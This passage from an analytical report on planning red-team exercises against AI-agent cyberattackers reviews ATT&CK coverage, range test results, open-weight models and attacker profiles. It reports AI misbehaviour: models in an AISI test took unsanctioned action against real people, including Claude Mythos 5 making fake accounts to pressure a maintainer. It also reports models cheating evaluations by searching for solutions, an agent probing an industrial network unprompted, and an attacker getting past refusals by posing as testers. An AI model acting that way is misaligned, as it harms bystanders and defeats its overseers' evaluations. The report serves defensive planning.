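The technique table in MITRE ATT&CK's own entry on the campaign leaves out much of this. It lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, four fewer than Anthropic counted. The entry's opening summary mentions lateral movement and "minimal human involvement", but none of the catalogue's lateral-movement techniques is among the 26. Guru and colleagues include two, remote login and the exploitation of remote services. Analysts with different evidence can classify the same behaviour differently, so neither count is necessarily wrong, and MITRE does record that the group used stolen credentials on several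 internal systems. But testers who built an exercise from the table alone could easily leave out both the movement between machines and the AI agent.

Suppose an agent breaks into the accounting firm. It finds a password on a laptop, fails to open the file server with it, reads a memo, and uses the password on the payroll system instead. ATT&CK has entries for finding the password, using it and collecting data. It has no entries for how the result of one step determined the next, for the decision to abandon the file server, or for the agent carrying out the attack without a person. Guru and colleagues name the same three omissions.

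All three can affect an exercise. If testers follow the list faithfully but meet before every new stage, the two IT staff have hours to notice something. An agent would not have given them that time.

The score of 100 supports this explanation less than it seems to, because no part of the formula measures how well an attacker links techniques. A state-sponsored group with clear intent, extensive help from a model and confirmed victims would score highly however it organised the work. The points for agentic tools do not set this attacker apart either, since 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The comparison shows that a very dangerous attacker can have an ordinary list of techniques. The investigators' interpretation that the scaffold made this attacker dangerous is plausible, but it rests on one campaign.

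### Weaknesses of the study

As in the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic saw only what passed through Claude, and some attackers use several models. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intruder who used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against Mexican government organisations. Dragos worked from material that another company, Gambit Security, had recovered. If such an intruder wrote malware with one model and moved through the network with another, each provider would see only part of the attack. The 6.5 percent figure is therefore the share of accounts that Anthropic saw using Claude for lateral movement, and the share of attackers who use any AI for it could be higher.

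The study also covers only people whom Anthropic caught. It misses attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers and those who disguised their purpose well enough to avoid detection. A group can also share one account or spread its work over many, so an account does not always represent one person.

All 13,873 observations fitted an existing ATT&CK category, but the selection of accounts weakens this result. The researchers chose accounts whose activities they could map to ATT&CK, then searched the summaries for techniques, so behaviour that did not fit ATT&CK had little chance of being recorded as an observation.

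Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33 to 56 percent. Improved safeguards could have caught more serious attackers in the second half of the year, or gathered more evidence on each. They cite the simultaneous shift towards work inside networks as a sign that behaviour really changed, though better detection could have produced some of that shift too. The position of the threshold also partly explains the size of the jump. A third of the accounts were above it in the first half and just over half in the second, so it lies near the middle of the distribution, where a modest rise in scores moves many accounts above it.

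Part of the pattern may come from the scoring itself. Lateral movement, password theft and web shells carry the highest risk weights, according to Guru and colleagues, so accounts using them would be expected to score highly. When the researchers removed technical skill from the score, the ranking of all 832 accounts barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96) and the top six stayed in the same order. The ranking therefore depends little on the skill grade, including any bias in Claude's marking, but this test did not examine the effect of the technique weights or the extra points for agentic tools. The extra points are probably the smaller worry, because people who used only the chat interface had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

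The correlation of 0.27 comes only from banned accounts. The sample therefore leaves out the harmless end of the scale, which usually weakens a correlation. The number of techniques might separate attackers from ordinary users better than it separates attackers from one another.

The simple counts are the most reliable result, as a description of what detected attackers asked one company's model to do. The trend is less certain. GTG-1002 was an agentic attacker with an ordinary list of techniques, and that one case is enough to show that such a list can fail to identify an agentic attacker.

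### What MITRE has changed

MITRE ATT&CK has treated AI mainly as something attackers acquire or consult while preparing. An older entry covers obtaining access to AI tools and is grouped with entries for obtaining malware and stolen certificates. *Query Public AI Services* (2026), created in March, covers attackers who ask a chatbot to research a target's staff, technology or business partners. Its examples are two state-linked hacking groups, Kimsuky and APT42. MITRE warns that most of this activity, such as asking a chatbot who runs payroll at an accounting firm, happens where the target cannot see it, and advises defenders to concentrate on later stages, such as the break-in.

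The number of tactics has grown from 14 to 15 since the study, but not because of AI. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic of evading defences into hiding from security tools and impairing them. The October release added more AI techniques but no further tactic. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, counts nine additions in that release, including prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack on AI systems, so it does not help a red team describe an attacker who uses an agent. MITRE's separate catalogue, ATLAS, does not help with this either, because it covers attacks that target AI, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.

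Guru and colleagues propose that MITRE add categories to ATT&CK for agentic, autonomous and decision-making behaviour that links several techniques. They say Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE. The new categories would have to cut across the existing ones because ATT&CK's tactics are an attacker's aims, and an agent can run without supervision while pursuing any of them.

It is reasonable to object to including autonomy in ATT&CK, because the catalogue is useful to defenders when techniques leave traces they can look for. Defenders can rarely tell from a victim's logs whether a person approved a step, so an "autonomous" label might appear only where a provider had published a report. Autonomy may belong instead in the description of the attacker, next to the attacker's aims and resources.

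MITRE already has a partial remedy for the missing links between steps. *Attack Flow* (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026) presents the fourth version of a format for recording an intrusion as a connected sequence of actions (ATT&CK techniques), conditions and decision points. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends that red teams use it to build emulation plans on realistic sequences. A flow could show that the agent at the accounting firm turned to the payroll system after failing at the file server. But it would record only the route the agent took through one network, so a red team that replayed it would again be following a fixed plan.

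### Whether the existing techniques are enough

Many defenders think the catalogue needs no such repair. They argue that alerts respond to what happens on a computer, and that extracting a stored password leaves the same traces whether a person or an agent chose to do it, so a company that can detect the techniques can also detect the agent. According to Hermes Codex, MITRE similarly holds that AI changes the scale and tooling of attacks but not attackers' goals.

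The incidents so far largely support this. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) covers research, released around the Black Hat security conference in August, that found attacks becoming faster and more numerous without new methods replacing the old. Unit 42 analysed two AI-assisted campaigns in Latin America and found that the attackers in one, against a Mexican transport organisation, relied on "living off the land", the long-established practice of misusing programs already installed on the victim's machines. The intruder in the Mexican government case also attacked a water utility. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the models produced no new ways of attacking industrial equipment there, but they helped to write 17,000 lines of code for work inside the network and refined tools almost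 as fast as the attacker needed them.

For someone writing alerts, this is a good argument, because few new techniques have appeared that would justify new alerts. Feffer's qualification is that an alert that recognises two implementations out of eight gives less protection against an attacker who can produce a third on demand, so a defender may need to cover the old techniques more thoroughly.

The argument is less useful for planning an exercise, as the water utility intrusion shows. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that the intrusion stood out because the AI identified a neighbouring network that controlled physical equipment, although nobody had told it to look for industrial systems. The attempt to get into that network failed. In ATT&CK's terms, the AI had carried out ordinary discovery, and a good discovery alert would have been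 as likely to catch the AI as to catch a person. But a red team working from the intruder's earlier techniques, with government records as the agreed target, would have had no reason to test the industrial network.

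## What offensive AI agents can do in controlled tests

A red team has to decide what an AI agent can do before giving one to its imitated attacker. Real intrusions provide only partial evidence, because investigators rarely see all the failed attempts. In a controlled test, researchers know what was on the network, what they gave the agent and how often it tried.

The simplest tests give the agent one task, such as exploiting a flaw in one program. Others give it a server to break into. The most demanding use a cyber range, an isolated network for attack and defence exercises, where the agent must work through many machines to reach its goal. Good results on small tasks do not guarantee good results on large ones. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) cites CAIBench, a set of security tests on which models scored about 70 percent on knowledge questions but only 20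 to 40 percent in multi-step scenarios. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), published in July, reached a similar conclusion and put success rates on whole-network tests below 10 percent, but the best models now far exceed that figure.

### Reconnaissance and known flaws

The best evidence on finding a way into a single server comes from *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, June 2026), which tested 19 models on 300 servers. Each server ran one program with a publicly documented flaw that lets an outsider take control, alongside one or three services with no known flaws. The agent received standard security tools and the server's address, and had to identify the running services, work out which was vulnerable and break in. The researchers stopped it at a preset limit, such as 40 minutes or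 40 steps. Each model had three tries at each server and was counted as successful if at least one worked.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best. It broke into 69.3 percent of the 150 servers with one harmless service and 68.7 percent of the 150 with three, so the extra services hardly affected its success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind, and the weakest model, released in September 2024, broke into 12.0 and 10.7 percent.

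The 300 servers contained only 30 different flaws, each found on ten servers. A model that could not exploit one flaw might therefore fail on all ten servers that had it, so the percentages are less precise than results from 300 independent tests. The models were also old by the time the results appeared, as the newest dated from December 2025. Success rates correlated strongly with scores on a general benchmark (r = 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others), so current models would probably do better.

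Gemini also exploited a flaw that became public after its training data ended, a kind that Luo and colleagues describe as unknown from the model's point of view. Somebody else had already found the flaw and added an exploit for it to the agent's toolkit, so Gemini's achievement was recognising that the exploit applied.

A red team can therefore assume that an agent will often find and exploit a well-known, unpatched flaw on a server it can reach. If the accounting firm has not patched its upload page for two years, the red team does not need to assume a highly skilled attacker.

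### New vulnerabilities

The evidence that agents can find new flaws is more recent and more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the security company ran with OpenAI in 2026 on current software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It found several zero-days, including flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains a browser break-in, so the browser flaw would not have been enough for a complete attack under ordinary settings.

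The model solved 63 percent of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human predictions of difficulty are a poor guide to how an agent will perform. Some challenges required only a known flaw, so not all of the 86 successes involved discovering a new one.

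Writing an exploit for a known flaw is a separate skill. ExploitBench tests it with 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 percent on this benchmark but 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been in its training data, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the lower score is the better guide for a company that installs patches promptly.

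An exercise can reasonably include an attacker who turns a recent patch into an exploit. Assuming the attacker has a zero-day is a bigger step. This is plausible for an attacker with the best models and time to use them, but the tests do not show that an agent can find a zero-day on demand in whatever software the target runs.

### Credentials and lateral movement

Agents are good at taking a password and logging in with it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports tests in which an agent had to break into a machine and install a working copy of a language model on it. In the results for two of the models, the agent obtained credentials, logged in remotely and gained full control of the machine in all 73 runs that got under way. Only eight of those runs produced a working copy. The perfect success rate on the break-in steps suggests that the target was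 easy, but it also shows that breaking in was no longer the difficult part.

Weaker models are less consistent. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (May 2026) describes 100 runs by each of four models against one unchanging target. Gemini Flash-Lite listed the contents of the file server in 85 runs, downloaded files in 32 and read the credentials in only two. Qwen2.5-coder:14b, a small model that runs on modest hardware, listed the contents in slightly fewer runs but read the credentials in 60.

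Lateral movement is harder to test because it needs a network. *RangeFactory* (August 2026) describes 1,148 automatically built ranges, made by placing each of 287 attack routes in four network settings. The best of four models failed on nearly half of the ranges, even with the most helpful of three levels of information about the task. Moving the same route from the smallest network to the largest lowered success by about ten percentage points and raised the number of actions by 51 to 74 percent and the time by 71 to 84 percent. Larger networks therefore mainly slowed the agents, and in an exercise the extra activity gives the blue team more to notice.

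The best models have since done better. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in Irregular's self-contained simulations of network attacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded 94 percent of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs cyber ranges that require an agent to combine these skills over hours.

### Whole attacks and recovery from failure

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues at AISI used ranges of this kind, which the security company SpecterOps helped to design and build. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a wiki that summarises guidance from Britain's National Cyber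 Security Centre (NCSC), reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15.6 steps on average in early 2026. The best model 18 months earlier had completed fewer than two. The Opus 4.6 runs had extended processing time, so the extra processing may explain part of the gain.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack. The spring results below come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the summer result comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. The December results come from Martin (2026), *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, and Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

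| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Spring |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 | Spring |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 | Spring |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Summer |
| Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 | December |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 | December |
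| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December |

Zero Energy is the most important of these ranges because its builders tried to make it secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted attack route. AISI spent five months on it with SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start.

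The same runs provide the best evidence on how models recover from failure. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Irregular tested recovery more directly in ten long scenarios where the agent had to adapt when an intermediate step failed. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

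An earlier, much-quoted demonstration provides weaker evidence. *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain* (Palmer, 2026) describes tests that Cato Networks, a network security company, published in July. Given a single instruction, GPT-5.5 went from reconnaissance to data theft in a laboratory copy of a typical company network. It gained administrator rights over the network in about 40 minutes and tried another route when an expected one failed. However, the 40-minute run drew on lessons from six earlier scenarios, so it does not show how fast the model would be on an unfamiliar network. Cato warned against treating the results as evidence of new attack methods or as typical of every company.

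Together with the December results, these tests justify an exercise that would have been speculative two years ago, in which the attacker works through the night from one foothold and changes its route when blocked.

### Deceiving people and avoiding notice

The evidence that AI agents can carry out social engineering, the deception of employees, is much weaker. None of the range tests above measures this ability, and AISI's early ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. The most striking evidence arose by accident during a cyber test, when agents with internet access "took sustained action against real people," according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (August 2026) reported that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's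 later *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 had made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

So an agent may turn to deception without being told to, but a few stray runs cannot show how often the deception would work. If the exercise at the accounting firm includes a fake client, the red team should model the client's behaviour on attackers who have used that trick rather than on these tests.

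It is also uncertain how well AI agents can avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent in Irregular's evasion tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent, even though Astra was far better at long operations. NCSC guidance from early 2026 described AI attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect. A red team that makes its emulated agent stealthy as well as tireless therefore has little evidence for the stealth.

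### Why a score is not a breach rate

Every server in the June test had a serious flaw, so the 69.3 percent success rate is not the share of companies an agent could break into. If only one company in ten exposed a server like that, the same agent would get into about 7 percent of all companies (0.693 × 0.1), even if they had no other defenses. The Last Ones also contains an intentional route to the goal. Zero Energy is less open to this objection than any earlier range, but one well-designed network cannot represent the variety of real ones.

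AISI's ranges had no active defenders, so an agent on The Last Ones could set off any number of alerts without penalty. At the accounting firm, one of the two IT staff might unplug the office manager's laptop after the first alert. Even the quickest run on Zero Energy lasted more than five hours, which could give staff time to notice an attack. A few researchers have tested agents against AI defenders, but most published scores measure only whether an attack is possible when nobody responds.

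Limits on computing, by contrast, lower the scores. AISI usually allows 2.5 million tokens per task. It says that without this cap the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate how long a task they can manage. On the ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably still improve beyond that. A patient, well-funded attacker could therefore do better than the published figures.

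Another difference is that AISI and CAISI tested the leading American models with their cyber safeguards switched off, to find out what the models can do, while the public gets a more restrictive version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber assistance in its tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards make an attack harder for a customer, but not impossible, since GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals by posing as legitimate testers.

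Models in tests can also draw on published solutions, which don't exist for an attacker's target. *Big Enough to Break Out* (September 2026) used three public practice machines and warns that solutions to them may be in the training data. Some models also look for solutions during the test. The Decoder reports that every frontier model in one set of AISI's cyber evaluations tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was the most likely to search the internet for solutions.

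Official statements sometimes omit these conditions. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury say that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at higher speed and lower cost. That now seems fair for an undefended network. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", and none of the scores above comes from a test against a company whose staff were trying to stop the agent.

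### How repeated attempts change a success rate

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life, a small corporate network, in three of ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 66 percent in three attempts (1 − 0.7³), 83 percent in five and 97 percent in ten. Each successful attack cost about $42, so the price of ten attempts would deter few attackers.

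Those percentages are imprecise. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 11 to 60 percent (the 95 percent Wilson interval), so the chance of at least one success in three attempts could be between 29 and 94 percent. These samples are also too small to show that Kimi, with three successes, is better than Claude Mythos 5, with two.

The formula also helps interpret the June test, which counted a server as beaten if any of three tries worked. Gemini's score of 69.3 percent could mean a success rate of only 32.5 percent per try, if all the servers were equally difficult and the tries independent. At the other extreme, Gemini could have beaten the same 69.3 percent of servers on every try and never beaten the rest, in which case a single try would have produced the same score.

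That second possibility is the most common reason that attempts are not independent. Suppose an agent can always break into three of ten companies but never into the other seven, because those seven require a skill it lacks. Its average success rate is 30 percent, as before, but ten attempts on each company still get it into only three. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of Irregular's ten long scenarios and failed every attempt at the tenth.

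Attempts also affect one another on a live network. Luo and colleagues rebuilt the server after each attempt, so earlier attempts could not affect later ones. At the accounting firm, a failed attempt may lock an account or prompt the IT staff to change a password, making the next attempt less likely to work. If nobody notices the failed attempt, the next one may be more likely to work, because the attacker can reuse its map of the network. A red team should decide which of these situations it is imitating before it multiplies a range score by a number of attempts.

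### How far open-weight models lag

The strongest results come from closed models, which people can use only through a company that may refuse requests or ban accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Open-weight models therefore determine how much capability an unsophisticated attacker can count on.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the best open-weight model at the time. It matched closed models from February on 70 short tasks, and on the ranges it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it had few ranges. It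 also could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the technical skill for the next step or because they lost track of a long plan.

Kimi K3, released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI in July, narrowed the gap with the best American models but did not close it. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The gap was wider for the most serious outcome, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 produced no such exploits in 41 tasks, while the leading models produced 20 on average.

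The latest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), finds that Moonshot's next model matches Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about four months after Mythos 5, and made its weights free to download in November. On a harder version of Doing Life, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither model solved Zero Energy. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks.

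Cheaper models widen access further. In July, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but did not get as far.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a rough idea of when they can no longer treat a capability as rare, but it doesn't limit what criminals can use, since some of them get past the safeguards of closed models. If a gap of four to seven months persists, open-weight models will match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, between about March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier in 2027. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce the biggest recent jumps, and they have not yet made the jump to Zero Energy.

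## Choosing and describing the attacker to imitate

Tests on cyber ranges show what an AI agent can do on a network that nobody is defending. A red team also has to decide who would use such an agent against its client and how much of the work that attacker would leave to the agent. The team records these decisions in an attacker profile, a written description of the attacker it will imitate.

A description of a human intruder's aim, way in and techniques may be enough to plan an exercise. Describing an attacker who uses AI takes more detail. For example, a gang that leaves an AI agent running overnight calls for a different exercise from one that stops work at night, even if both have the same aim and techniques.

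### What goes into the profile

The attacker's aim should be precise enough for the testers to know when they have achieved it. "Copy the payroll file and threaten to publish it" is more useful than "steal data" because it identifies the file to look for. The exercise begins from whatever access the attacker is assumed to have, which may be none, a password they bought, or control of a machine inside the network.

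Model access covers which model the attackers use and on what terms. Attackers who rely on a closed model may lose their account halfway through an attack. Those who run an open-weight model avoid that risk, but their model is usually less capable.

The description should specify how autonomous the attacker is at each stage of the intrusion. A single label such as "semi-autonomous" would fit both GTG-1002, whose operators approved each riskier stage, and attackers who break in by hand and then leave the agent to work alone. The blue team would see pauses for approval only when facing the first group.

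Describing an attacker's tempo takes two numbers, how fast the attacker works when active and how much of the time it is active. In one of Unit 42's cases, the agent ran a new command every ten or eleven seconds but was active for only 140 minutes over two days. A red team that copied only the pace would run a far more intense attack than the real one.

The number of simultaneous targets matters even to an organisation that is only one of them, because it limits how much human attention each target gets. An operator with 200 targets and an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. The money and time available to the attackers determine how often they can try again.

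How much the attackers tolerate being noticed depends on what they would lose if a defender saw them, which may be a rented server or three years of undetected access. Their stopping point comes when they have what they came for, have failed too often or can see the blue team looking for them. The client also sets limits at which the exercise must end, but those belong in the rules of engagement.

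These nine entries constrain one another. For example, if a profile gives one operator 200 targets, three approvals per target and a single weekend, then at five minutes per approval the reviews would take 50 hours, but a weekend has only 48. Either the operator approves steps without reading them, so the agent is in effect choosing them, or the group has more staff or fewer targets than the profile lists. This quick calculation can expose an implausible attacker before the exercise starts.

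### Two attackers for one hospital

Imagine a hospital with 400 beds, whose cardiology patients include the country's defence minister. It has a patient-records system, a schedule for its operating theatres, a backup server and a portal that doctors use to log in from home. Three security staff work on weekdays. At night an outside company watches the alerts and phones whoever is on call.

An extortion group and an espionage service might both attack this hospital, and both might use AI.

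| Entry | Extortion group | Espionage service |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lock the records and the theatre schedule, copy some records and demand payment | Read the minister's medical file, and go on reading it for a year |
| Starting access | A doctor's portal password, bought from a criminal broker | None |
| Model access | An open-weight model on rented machines | A commercial model, through accounts in the names of invented companies |
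| Autonomy at each stage | People buy the password; the agent chooses every step inside the network; people negotiate the payment | AI researches staff, drafts messages and later sorts stolen documents; a person chooses and carries out every step inside the network |
| Tempo | Seconds between actions, day and night, from Friday evening | A few actions a day, in office hours |
| Simultaneous targets | 200 | One |
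| Budget | $100 a run, up to three runs | Three officers for four months |
| Tolerance of being noticed | High, as an alert costs the group one victim in 200 | Very low, as an alert may end the operation |
| Stopping point | Payment, or a third failed run | Withdrawal at the first sign of an investigation, with a return months later |

The first profile produces a short exercise that begins on a Friday night with a valid password. The group would have finished or moved on by Monday, when the security staff return. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the monitoring company phones anyone, and whether the person who answers has the authority to disconnect the records system at three in the morning.

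An exercise based on the second profile would take weeks. A model might find the programme of a conference the cardiologist attended and draft a message to the cardiologist's secretary that mentions the conference. After that, the hospital faces a human intruder who is in no hurry. Its best chance of catching the intruder may be to notice an account opening the file of a patient whom the account's owner has no reason to look up.

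A red team that merged the two into one "AI-enabled attacker" might end up with an agent that works all weekend, never sets off an alert and writes perfect emails. The evidence for such an attacker is poor, because agents have so far been much better at long operations than at avoiding detection.

### Why volume attackers gain most

The two profiles follow an argument by the head of Google's red teams. *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, 2026) holds that attackers will adopt agents according to what they gain from working at scale. Ransomware groups and initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell the access, value volume and speed. They lose little if an agent is somewhat clumsier than a person, and they save on labour. Fabian cites healthcare organisations as an example of the vulnerable targets that such groups already attack indiscriminately. Attackers who pursue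 specific targets hesitate to use agents, because an unpredictable agent makes noise that defenders can detect, and the attackers may lose expensive tools or access that took a long time to get.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a successful attack brings a gang $20,000. If p is the chance of success, G the gain and c the cost of an attempt, the average result of an attempt is

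E = pG − c.

A successful attack earns $20,000. An attempt by people costs $5,000 and succeeds 10 percent of the time, so it loses $3,000 on average (0.10 × 20,000 − 5,000). An agent run succeeds only 2 percent of the time, but it costs $100, so it earns $300 on average (0.02 × 20,000 − 100).

The same formula shows which victims become worth attacking. The human team breaks even when a success brings in $50,000 (5,000 ÷ 0.10), and the agent when it brings in $5,000 (100 ÷ 0.02). A small clinic that could pay $8,000 was therefore not worth the human team's time, but an agent would make an average profit of $60 per attack on it.

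Low odds also matter less to an attacker who can try often. For the price of one human attempt, the gang can run the agent against 50 targets and expect one success and a profit of $15,000. If the attempts are independent, it still has about a 36 percent chance of no success (0.98⁵⁰). With 200 targets, the expected number of victims rises to four and the chance of complete failure falls below 2 percent. The risk to any single hospital on the list is lower, at about 6 percent if the gang makes three runs against it with a 2 percent chance of success each.

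Officials agree that the most capable AI models make attacks easier, but they give no figures for how much. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, wrote in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) that these models "reduce the price of admission for attackers". Yong (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements paper *When machines attack*, likewise finds that they reduce the expertise, time and resources needed for sophisticated attacks.

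A cost of $100 is plausible, given that a successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on a small test network cost about $42. The 2 percent chance of success is harder to defend. The cybercrime group UAT-10147 ran commands on about one in 540 machines with one kind of web-hosting software. Even if each compromised machine had been worth $20,000, an attempt would have brought in only $37 on average. Such a low success rate could still be profitable if most attempts were automated probes that cost almost nothing, with no agent spending hours on each machine. A red team should therefore set the cost and the chance of success together, since attackers who spend less on each target usually get into a smaller share of them.

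Fabian's second claim, that targeted attackers hesitate, needs one more term in the formula. Let q be the chance that defenders notice the attempt and L what the attacker then loses, so that

E = pG − c − qL.

In the table below, defenders notice 5 percent of human attempts and 30 percent of agent runs. If noticed, the gang loses a $500 server, and the espionage service loses tools and access worth $500,000. The espionage service would gain $1 million from the minister's file. Both attackers have the same costs and chances of success, to isolate the effect of what they have at stake.

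| Attempt | Expected gain | Cost | Expected loss from being noticed | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang, people | $2,000 | $5,000 | $25 | −$3,025 |
| Gang, agent | $400 | $100 | $150 | +$150 |
| Espionage service, people | $100,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 | +$70,000 |
| Espionage service, agent | $20,000 | $100 | $150,000 | −$130,100 |

The gang should use the agent and the espionage service should use people, though either conclusion could change. For example, if agents became as hard to detect and as successful as people, the service would save $4,900 per attempt by switching.

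### Spies who did use agents

The known espionage cases fit this argument less well than the hospital example does. GTG-1002 showed little hesitation in letting Claude do most of the hands-on work, but its operators themselves made the riskier decisions, where a mistake could have exposed the operation. The group also relied mostly on open-source tools, so it had less to lose than an attacker with its own expensive tools.

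The formula shows why that arrangement might pay. If being noticed by defenders would cost an espionage service $100,000 and the other numbers stay the same, an unsupervised agent run loses about $10,000 on average. If a reviewer who checks the risky steps reduces the chance of being noticed from 30 to 10 percent, the run has an average gain of about $10,000. That is before subtracting the reviewer's pay, but GTG-1002's reviews took minutes.

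VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked group, fits Fabian's August 2026 article less well. Two months after the article appeared, the group used agents against more than 200 organisations. The agents avoided machines with endpoint detection software, so the group did care about being noticed, but it worked at the scale that Fabian associates with criminals.

Distinguishing attackers by whether they seek volume or a specific target fits these cases better than dividing them into criminals and spies. An intelligence service that will take secrets from any of 200 companies can tolerate losing a few of them, unlike one that wants a particular minister's file. The espionage profile for the hospital is reasonable because the service has a single target. If it wanted health data on the whole population and could get it from any of fifty hospitals, its profile should look much more like the extortion group's.

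These cases show that some spies delegate work to AI agents, but not how many are reluctant to. Investigators found GTG-1002 through its use of a commercial model. An intelligence service that kept AI agents out of its operations, or quietly ran a private model, would be less likely to appear in any report.

### Observed or anticipated attackers

Practitioners disagree about whether a red team should imitate only attackers that somebody has observed. One practical reason to do so is that a hospital board asked to pay for night staff can reasonably want to know whether anyone has really attacked this way, and an incident report can show that someone has. Using documented behaviour also restrains the testers, who might otherwise design the attack they would most enjoy carrying out.

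Evidence about attackers arrives late. Cisco Talos first reported on UAT-10147 in August 2026 and published its analysis of the group's files in December. Formal tests add further delay. Under the European Commission's regulation on threat-led penetration testing, intelligence gathering typically takes about four weeks and the active attack lasts at least twelve. By the last day, the testers may be following a scenario that analysts wrote three months earlier from reports that were already old. Open-weight models recently took only four to seven months to catch up with closed ones. The regulation allows some correction during the attack, because the intelligence provider stays available and the testers can change their plan with approval.

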